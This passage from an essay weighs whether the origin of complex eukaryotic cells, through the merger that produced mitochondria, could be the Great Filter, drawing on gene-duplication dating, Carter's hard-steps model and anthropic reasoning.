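Fossils are unlikely to settle whether complex cells arose more than once. The oldest widely accepted eukaryotic fossils are about 1.78 billion years old. *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes* (Kay, Spang and colleagues, 2025) points out that palaeontologists identify them as eukaryotes largely from signs of an internal skeleton made of the protein actin, which archaea had already evolved. Mills and colleagues suggest that some of these fossils could be organisms descended from separate mergers between archaea and bacteria, but there is no positive evidence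 for this.

Zachar and Szathmáry (2017) argue in *Breath-giving cooperation* that any parallel attempts should have left a signal in the family tree of life, and we don't see one. The objection is fair for lineages that survived, but an extinct lineage leaves nothing in the tree unless some of its genes passed into organisms that are still alive.

A second explanation is that the first success blocked later ones. Mills and colleagues give the example of bacteria that get energy from light, which evolved two systems for capturing it, one based on retinal and one on chlorophyll, with complementary strengths. Each system may have prevented another of its own type from evolving. Early eukaryotes might similarly have filled every niche in which a new lineage of complex cells could have started.

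Marinov questioned this in a comment on the Sandwalk blog post *Story-telling and the origin of eukaryotes* (2015), arguing that a new partnership between prokaryotes wouldn't necessarily compete with eukaryotes, so nothing stops one from arising today. The objection has some force, since prokaryotes still live alongside eukaryotes almost everywhere. But a new partnership would also have to avoid being eaten by modern predators, which the first eukaryotes didn't face.

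The third explanation is that a step destroys the conditions that allowed it. Life probably began in an atmosphere with almost no oxygen, and later organisms added large amounts of oxygen, so life might be unable to start again on Earth however easily it started the first time. This explanation is less convincing for eukaryotes, because many habitats without oxygen remain, and archaea and bacteria still live together in them.

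Booth and Doolittle (2015), in *Eukaryogenesis, how special really?*, had already suggested that relatives that were almost eukaryotes once existed and died out. According to Mills and colleagues, Booth and Doolittle nevertheless called it "ecologically naive" to suppose that the ancestors of living eukaryotes outcompeted all of these relatives. But a group can go extinct without a superior rival, since small groups also die out through bad luck.

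More broadly, they complain that biologists call the origin of eukaryotes a singularity without rigorous statistical support. In a passage that Marinov quotes on Sandwalk, they observe that the exact series of steps leading to the red kangaroo or to Mozart is also laughably improbable. Any particular result of a long history is improbable. This is a good answer to the one-in-10^40 argument, but it doesn't show that complex cells are likely. The Great Filter concerns the chance of getting any cell that can support complex life, which is a much broader category than the cell we have.

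Lane and Martin answered with a letter titled *Eukaryotes really are special, and mitochondria are why*. Booth and Doolittle replied with *Being and becoming eukaryotes*. What eukaryotes are is a separate matter from how they arose, since mitochondria could make them as special as Lane and Martin believe without being hard to acquire.

### How often do cells merge?

Bacteria have become organelles in other lineages. The chloroplasts of plants and algae descend from a cyanobacterium that a eukaryote took in more than a billion years ago. The amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora* acquired a different cyanobacterium only 90 to 140 million years ago. Its photosynthetic bodies, called chromatophores, import proteins encoded in the amoeba's nucleus, a hallmark of organelles. In 2024 Tyler Coale, Jonathan Zehr and colleagues reported a nitrogen-fixing organelle in the marine alga *Braarudosphaera bigelowii*.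 It also descends from a cyanobacterium, imports proteins from its host and divides in step with it. The partnership is probably about 100 million years old.

That makes two new organelles in the past 140 million years. At that rate, eukaryotes would have acquired about 24 in 1.7 billion years. Yet apart from mitochondria, the only well-established older case is the chloroplast. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, and modern eukaryotes may acquire organelles more readily than early ones did. Still, we would expect this pattern if most successful mergers eventually disappear. Biologists know of only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly know nothing about their organelle.

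But all these hosts were eukaryotes, and many eukaryotes can swallow bacteria. If the host of the first mitochondria was a simple archaeon, the relevant comparison is with mergers between prokaryotes, which are very rare. In 2015 Marinov could think of only two examples. One is in mealybugs, sap-sucking insects whose cells contain the bacterium *Tremblaya*, which contains another bacterium, *Moranella*. The other is a bacterium that lives inside mitochondria. He knew of no case in which the host was an archaeon.

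Neither example closely matches the origin of mitochondria. *Tremblaya* lives sheltered inside an insect cell, and a mitochondrion stopped being an independent organism long ago. These examples show that a bacterium can live inside another bacterium or a descendant of one, but not that two free-living prokaryotes readily form a lasting partnership. *Paulinella* is the better comparison if the first host already had an internal skeleton and could engulf its neighbours. The merger therefore looks more or less rare depending on what kind of cell the host was.

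### Did complexity come before mitochondria?

The closest known relatives of the host are the Asgard archaea, which biologists first identified in 2015 from DNA in deep-sea sediment. Asgard archaea have versions of many proteins once thought unique to eukaryotes, including actin and proteins that reshape membranes. Those grown in the laboratory have long protrusions supported by an internal skeleton. But they are about the size of ordinary prokaryotes, have no visible organelles and depend on other microbes living around them.

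Kay and colleagues dated gene duplications to try to work out when the rest appeared. When a cell accidentally copies a gene, the two copies can evolve different functions. If eukaryotes in general have both copies, the duplication happened before their common ancestor, and the differences between the copies indicate roughly how long before. They built a family tree of life from 62 genes, set its timescale with 18 fossil calibrations, and used it to date duplications in 135 gene families, 95 of archaeal and 40 of bacterial origin. Their model allows the rate of evolution to vary between branches.

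| Event | Estimated date (billion years ago) |
|---|---|
| Host's lineage splits from known Asgard archaea | 3.05–2.79 |
| Duplication behind branched actin filaments (ARP3) | 2.90–2.47 |
| Duplication behind organised microtubules (γ-tubulin) | 2.84–2.41 |
| Duplication behind transport between internal membranes (STX5) | 2.83–2.38 |
| Duplication behind digestive compartments (RAB7A, RAB9A and RAB9B) | 2.74–2.01 |
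| Mitochondrial lineage splits from known bacteria | 2.37–2.13 |
| Duplication behind protein import into mitochondria (TIM44) | 2.22–2.00 |
| Last common ancestor of living eukaryotes | 1.80–1.67 |

Kay and colleagues place the merger at about 2.2 billion years ago, when genes from the mitochondrial lineage began to duplicate. By then, 85% of the duplications in archaeal genes had already happened. They conclude that the host had an elaborate skeleton, internal membranes and at least the beginnings of a nucleus, but they can't tell whether it could already swallow other cells.

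Their method has weaknesses. A duplication date is only the earliest time at which the new copy could have taken on its present job, and it may have done so much later. Many genes specific to the nucleus, such as those for its pores, have no known prokaryotic relatives, so the analysis left them out. The dates also depend partly on the family tree. Kay and colleagues required duplications in genes from the mitochondrial lineage to be younger than that lineage's split from other bacteria, while those in archaeal genes could be several hundred million years older. They report that their conclusion holds under large changes to the tree.

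Speijer (2026), in *Eukaryogenesis*, explains the same differences between genes another way. Respiration produces reactive forms of oxygen that damage DNA, and he thinks the host, unlike the bacterium, had not evolved with oxygen. When the bacterium moved in, the host's genes would have mutated rapidly and come under strong selection for repair, so duplications from a short crisis could look hundreds of millions of years older than they are. This is possible, but the crisis would have to have affected archaeal genes much more than the bacterial genes that had moved into the same chromosomes.

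Speijer also asks why complex cells that never took in a bacterium have no living descendants, if they flourished for hundreds of millions of years. If extinction explains their absence, it could also have removed rival eukaryotes, so the single surviving lineage is weaker evidence that the step is improbable.

Earlier studies disagreed about when mitochondria arrived. Alexandros Pittis and Toni Gabaldón in 2016, and Julian Vosseberg and colleagues in 2021, estimated relative ages from the amount of change in each gene and found that mitochondria arrived fairly late. Fernando Tria and colleagues, including Martin, found in 2021 that more of the duplicated genes were bacterial, and concluded that mitochondria arrived at the start. Published dates for the split between the mitochondrial lineage and other bacteria range from 2.70 to 0.91 billion years ago.

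The same traits can also support the idea that the merger happened early. *Endosymbiotic selective pressure at the origin of eukaryotic cell biology* (2022) presents the internal compartments of eukaryotes as solutions to the problem of housing a partly independent organism inside the cell. On this view, the later arrival of chloroplasts added no new compartments because the existing ones already solved that problem.

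Bernabeu and colleagues add that the host probably had other bacterial partners. About 4% of the common ancestor's protein families came from the mitochondrial lineage, but nearly as many came from another group of bacteria, the Myxococcota, and about 2% came from the Planctomycetota. The Planctomycetota genes seem to have arrived before mitochondria. The host could evidently obtain bacterial genes without turning each donor into an organelle. However, these estimates also rely on the amount of change in genes, so they could be distorted in the way Speijer describes.

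A late merger is currently the better-supported view, though the exact dates are uncertain. It would make the acquisition of mitochondria seem less improbable, because a host with a flexible skeleton and internal transport already had much of what it needed to take in a bacterium. Eukaryotes as a whole could still have been unlikely. Only one known lineage of archaea became that complex, so the improbable step could have been the evolution of the host.

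### A limit on protein length

*The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition* (Muro, Ballesteros and colleagues, 2025) proposes that protein length, rather than energy, limited the complexity of prokaryotes. On this account, prokaryotes relied on proteins to control their genes, and greater complexity required longer proteins, until finding longer ones that worked became too hard. Eukaryotes escaped this limit by using DNA that doesn't code for protein to help control their genes, so genes could keep getting longer while proteins did not.

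The broad pattern is real, and *Beyond gene length* (2026) also describes average protein length as levelling off early in eukaryotic evolution while the number of coding segments per gene kept rising to about ten. But the plateau doesn't show that a failed search caused it. Most proteins are built from 20 kinds of amino acid, so a chain of 300 has about 10^390 possible sequences. A chain of 100 already has 10^130, far more than 10^40 cells could ever have tried. If blind search were the limit, proteins should have stopped getting longer at a much shorter length. Cells avoid the problem by modifying proteins that already work and joining pieces of them together.

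If Muro and colleagues are right, mitochondria may not have broken the barrier. Kay and colleagues think that splicing, which removes non-coding stretches from eukaryotes' gene transcripts, was already complex before the merger. The barrier would also be a poor reason to expect eukaryotes to be rare. If genes tend to grow longer on any planet with life, prokaryotes elsewhere would reach the same barrier, and how often they get past it would depend on how hard it is to evolve a new way of controlling genes.

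## Could this step be the Great Filter?

In *The Great Filter* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson tried to explain why space looks dead. Life on Earth spreads into every niche it can reach, so Hanson expected some of our descendants to settle other planets if they could. Settlers competing for matter and energy would eventually change how stars and even galaxies look. Astronomers see no such changes among roughly a billion trillion stars.

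Hanson listed nine steps from dead matter to visible colonisation: the right star system, a reproducing molecule such as RNA, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, our present stage, and the colonisation of space. At least one of these steps must be much less likely than it seems. Complex cells are the fourth step, although Hanson counted both archaea and eukaryotes as complex.

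Mills and colleagues note that most people who search for alien signals do not find the silence puzzling, because they have searched so little. Limited searching is a good explanation for why we have not detected faint radio signals, but a weaker one for why we have not seen engineering on the scale of galaxies. *The Great Filter* (Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra, 2026) argues that we would have noticed a wave of colonisation by now.

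### Who puts the filter at complex cells?

According to Wilman and colleagues, the origin of eukaryotes is the step most often suggested as an early filter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual reasons in *Where Are They?* (2008): prokaryotes took some 1.8 billion years to produce eukaryotes and, as far as we know, did it only once. Bostrom called the step an "excellent possible Great Filter", but also considered the origin of life, sex and multicellular organisms strong candidates.

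Lane and Martin's 2010 paper left open how often complex life arises on other planets. But Lane said elsewhere that year that the universe should be full of bacteria and that more complex life will be rare, as quoted in Nautilus' *The Unique Merger That Made You (and Ewe, and Yew)*.

In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Nick Lane* (2025), Lane estimated that the Milky Way has 20 to 40 billion wet, rocky planets and moons. He agreed that hundreds of millions of them might have life with something like DNA and ribosomes, though this is a guess. He called eukaryotes "the big one" among several bottlenecks, but disagreed when Patel suggested that only Earth had got past it.

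Lane thinks that prokaryotes may have taken in other cells scores of times and usually lost them. He also mentioned modelling in which both partners grew faster separately than together under most conditions. Scores of failures would show that such mergers usually fail, but we couldn't tell from them whether one in a hundred succeeds or one in a trillion.

Other researchers place the filter elsewhere or think it too early to say. In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) favour the genetic code and human language, because in each case a code and the machinery for reading it had to arise together. Futurism asked several scientists about Lane's view for its article *A Key Evolutionary Step May Mean Intelligent Alien Life Doesn’t Exist*. The biologist Mohamed Noor accepted Lane's history of Earth but thought that nobody can estimate the probability of life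 elsewhere from a single example. Another, Pierre Pontarotti, expected mergers on any planet with organisms like bacteria and eukaryotes, but this presupposes eukaryotes, whose origin is in question.

### How improbable would it have to be?

Suppose N planets have bacterial life, and each has a chance p of ever producing complex cells. On average, N × p of them succeed. For this step alone to leave about one success, p has to be about 1/N. If N is a billion, p has to be about one in a billion. If one planet in ten succeeds instead, 100 million planets have complex cells. This step then provides one of the nine factors of ten needed, and other steps have to provide the other eight.

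This step could make complex life rare without being the whole filter. If 300 million planets in the galaxy have bacteria and complex cells evolve on one in a thousand of them, the galaxy has 300,000 planets with complex cells.

The requirement is stricter if we would also notice colonisers from other galaxies. Bostrom puts the number of galaxies in the observable universe at about 100 billion. With a billion bacterial planets in each, N is 10^20. A step that succeeds once per galaxy has a success rate of one in 10^9, which accounts for only nine of the 20 factors of ten needed.

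Hanson expected the filter to consist of several steps rather than one. He estimated that there were seven to nine difficult biological steps, plus getting the right planet and surviving our present stage. Eleven steps with a 1% chance each would give an overall chance of 10^-22, or about one success among all the stars in the observable universe.

For the biological steps, Hanson equated a 1% chance with an average wait of 30 billion years, a hundred times the 0.3 billion years he thought each step took on Earth. This exaggerates the filter, because a slow step can use time that quicker steps leave over. Nine equally difficult steps would each need an average wait of about 120 billion years to have a combined chance of 10^-18 in a window of five billion years.

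### Why our existence does not settle it

Bostrom explains that complex cells could be rare even though they arose on Earth, the one planet we have studied closely. If only one planet in a billion produces them, there will be fewer observers like us than if one in ten does, but in either case all of those observers will find that complex cells arose on their own planet. Our existence doesn't set a minimum for p either, because an infinite universe would contain planets with complex cells however small p was.

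Some philosophers instead accept the self-indication assumption, which says that we should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things being equal. Under this assumption, our existence is evidence for a large p. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, concede that the assumption would undermine their conclusion. They set it aside because it has strange consequences, such as making us nearly certain, before any astronomical observation, that the universe is enormous or infinite.

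### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, so observers exist only on the rare planets where it evolved in time. He reasoned from when humans appeared, about halfway through the Sun's lifetime of some 10 billion years. He saw no reason why evolution should take about as long as a star burns. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth.

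On this view, our history included one or more hard steps, which are necessary steps expected to take much longer than a planet stays habitable. If a hard step is equally likely to happen in any million years, the chance that it has happened by time t is roughly proportional to t. The chance that n hard steps have all happened is roughly proportional to t^n, so with five steps, doubling the time makes success about 32 times as likely.

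On planets that complete all n steps within a window of length T, the dates of the steps behave like n points dropped at random on a line and numbered in order. The points divide the line into n + 1 gaps with the same average length. The k-th step is therefore expected at kT/(n + 1), and the average time left after the last step equals the average time between steps.

Carter originally proposed one or two hard steps, when Earth seemed likely to stay habitable for another five billion years. Later climate models reduced that estimate to about one billion, which implies shorter gaps between steps and more of them. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007) places the origin of eukaryotes third of six steps, after the origin of life and cyanobacteria and before sex, large animals and civilisation.

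In *Role of stellar physics in regulating the critical steps for life*, Lingam and Loeb (2018) preferred a model with five critical steps in a window of 5.5 billion years, which began 4.5 billion years ago and will end a billion years from now. The expected gap between steps is therefore 5.5/6, or about 0.92 billion years.

| Step | Expected time after start (billion years) | Estimated time after start (billion years) |
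|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 0.92 | 0.8 |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | 1.83 | 1.8 |
| Eukaryotes | 2.75 | 2.7 |
| Complex multicellular life | 3.67 | 3.7 |
| Humans | 4.58 | 4.5 |

The match is striking, but it is weak evidence for the model. Lingam and Loeb chose five steps to fit the date when humans appeared, and then looked for important events about 0.9 billion years apart. They dated photosynthesis to 2.7 billion years ago, but the estimates they cite range from 3.8 to 1.9 billion. The model also doesn't predict such even spacing, since the date of the third of five steps has a standard deviation of about a billion years.

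With so much scatter, many other versions of the model fit too. Someone who shares Lane's view of simple life might think that complex cells and human intelligence were the only hard steps. In that case, intelligence would appear at least as late as humans did on about a third of successful planets. We also can't use the model to identify which part of the origin of eukaryotes was hard. A third step expected 1.75 billion years ago is compatible with Kay and colleagues' dates for both the merger and the much earlier split between the host's lineage and known Asgard archaea.

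### Why timing cannot measure the filter

Even if complex cells were a hard step, we could infer almost nothing about how hard from when they appeared. Suppose they were the only hard step. If the expected wait is ten times the habitable window, about 9.5% of planets develop complex cells in time. If it is a million times the window, one planet in a million does. On the planets that succeed, complex cells appear on average 49.2% of the way through the window with the shorter wait and 50.0% with the longer one. In a window of 5.5 billion years, that is a difference of only 46 million years, so the fossil record could not show whether the step cuts the number of successful planets by a factor of ten or a million.

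Hanson illustrated this with someone who has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In the rare cases when all five open within the hour, the easiest takes about 35 seconds on average, close to its usual 36 seconds. The 10-hour and 100-hour locks take about 14 minutes each, and about 14 minutes remain at the end.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the dates to estimate the expected wait for each transition. They allowed waits from 10^-14 to 10^10 billion years and gave every tenfold range the same initial weight. They then updated on the dates, correcting for our being able to observe only a planet where every transition happened. In a model with three transitions (life, eukaryotes and intelligence), 99.8% of the final weight falls on waits so long that fewer than one planet in a hundred would complete all three in time. About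 70% falls on waits so long that fewer than one in 10^24 would.

A transition that took two billion years on Earth is unlikely to have an expected wait of only a few million, so the dates rule out the fastest rates. But they fit a wait of a trillion years about as well as a wait of a billion trillion. The weight given to the longest waits therefore depends on the upper limit, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge. If they had set it at about 40 billion years per transition, 10% of the weight would have gone to a better than one-in-ten chance of completing all three transitions.

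They consider such a low limit unrealistic, because a step that requires a precise combination of changes could take almost any length of time. If a step depends on 30 additional conditions, each met half the time, its rate falls about a billionfold. For eukaryotes, they cite a problem Koonin raised. When bacteria inside the host burst, pieces of their DNA would have invaded the host's genes. Without a nucleus or a way to splice out those pieces, the host could have made few working proteins. This would be a serious obstacle for a simple host, but a much smaller one if splicing came before the merger, as Kay and colleagues think.

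Astronomers may also be able to test the hard-steps model by studying planets around red dwarf stars. These stars last about a trillion years, which should give life much more time to complete the hard steps. If their planets were as habitable as Earth, intelligent life would be 10^4 to 10^10 times more likely to arise on one of them, depending on the number of steps. Since we orbit a different kind of star, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that something makes red dwarf planets much less habitable. Finding that these planets are as habitable as Earth would be evidence against the model.

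### Did complex cells have to wait for oxygen?

Mills and colleagues propose that there were no hard steps. They think Earth was at first unfit for eukaryotic cells, animals and humans, and that each became possible only when the environment changed. On this account, humans appeared late because geological processes took billions of years to create the conditions we need. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, but they reject Carter's assumption that nothing in particular should have delayed us.

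Oxygen is the most obvious cause of delay. Wilman and colleagues report that it began to accumulate in the atmosphere about 2.4 billion years ago and approached modern levels only about 400 million years ago. Hanson had already pointed out that the earliest eukaryotic fossils then known coincided with a rise in oxygen, so they might show when eukaryotes became common rather than when they evolved.

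Carter replied that life produced the oxygen. Cyanobacteria released it, and later organisms helped it accumulate when their carbon-rich remains were buried, so the rise of oxygen could have depended on a hard step. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried a model in which two late transitions, to land vertebrates and then to intelligence, could not begin until conditions were right. This made fast evolution more plausible, but more than 60% of the probability still fell on chances below one in 10^12. Again, that figure depends heavily on the range of waiting times they assumed.

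If the merger needed oxygen, it may have happened quite soon after oxygen became available. Kay and colleagues date it to about 2.2 billion years ago, only 200 million years after oxygen began to accumulate. Suppose a hard step could happen at any time from the start of that accumulation until a billion years from now. On planets where it succeeds, it would happen in the first 200 million years only 6% of the time, or 17% if two more hard steps had to follow. An easy step with an expected wait of 200 million years would happen that soon 63% of the time. The dates would then favour an easy step by a factor of roughly four to eleven. This is moderate evidence at best, because both dates could be wrong by more than the gap between them.

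It is also unclear whether the merger needed oxygen. Lane and Martin say that switching to oxygen increases a cell's ATP supply tenfold at most, and that the advantage of mitochondria does not depend on oxygen. The host in Martin's theory lived on hydrogen.

Biologists could test the oxygen explanation with better dates. If mitochondria are clearly older than the rise of oxygen, a lack of oxygen could not have delayed them. Biologists could also grow Asgard archaea with relatives of the mitochondrial ancestor to find out how little oxygen the partnership needs. Evidence that several lineages of complex cells appeared soon after oxygen rose would strongly support Mills and colleagues, although any that went extinct may have left no trace.

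A late arrival could have other explanations. Lingam and Loeb mention a "long fuse" model, in which evolution passes through many steps that are slow but likely. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, consider disasters that undo earlier steps. We can't determine p from any of these explanations. Even if complex cells arose late because they needed oxygen, oxygen might rise on very few planets, or the merger might be extremely improbable even where it does.

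### What finding life elsewhere would mean

Bostrom hopes that Mars is sterile. If life began independently on two planets around one star, it has probably begun on many others, so the filter must come later. Suppose someone thinks the filter is equally likely to be at the origin of life, at complex cells, or in our future. Finding bacteria on Mars that arose independently of life on Earth would all but rule out the origin of life and raise the probability of each of the other two from a third to about a half. The discovery would strengthen the case for complex cells as the filter, but it would make our own prospects look worse.

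The bacteria would have to have originated separately from life on Earth. Rocks knocked off one planet can land on another, and Hanson notes that if life spread between Earth and Mars this way, we would learn little about how easily it begins.

Nobody has confirmed life on Mars. In September 2025, Joel Hurowitz and colleagues reported a possible biosignature in mudstone that NASA's Perseverance rover had sampled in Jezero crater. The rock contains organic carbon alongside iron minerals that microbes often produce on Earth. These minerals can also form without life, so the rock needs closer study before the finding can bear on where the filter is.

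Finding complex cells that evolved independently of ours would suggest that this step is not the Great Filter. If only one bacterial planet in a billion produces such cells, a second case nearby would be an extraordinary coincidence, so we should conclude that the step is much easier than that. The filter would then have to lie between complex cells and civilisation, or ahead of us. Bostrom therefore thinks that more complex fossils would be worse news, and that a vertebrate fossil would be worse than one of a simple multicellular organism. If the cells showed no sign of a merger, Lane and Martin would also be wrong that complex life elsewhere needs one.

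We would learn less from failing to find complex cells. If astronomers could examine a thousand planets with bacterial life and found no complex cells, they could be fairly confident that p was below about one in 300. That would establish only two or three of the nine factors of ten.
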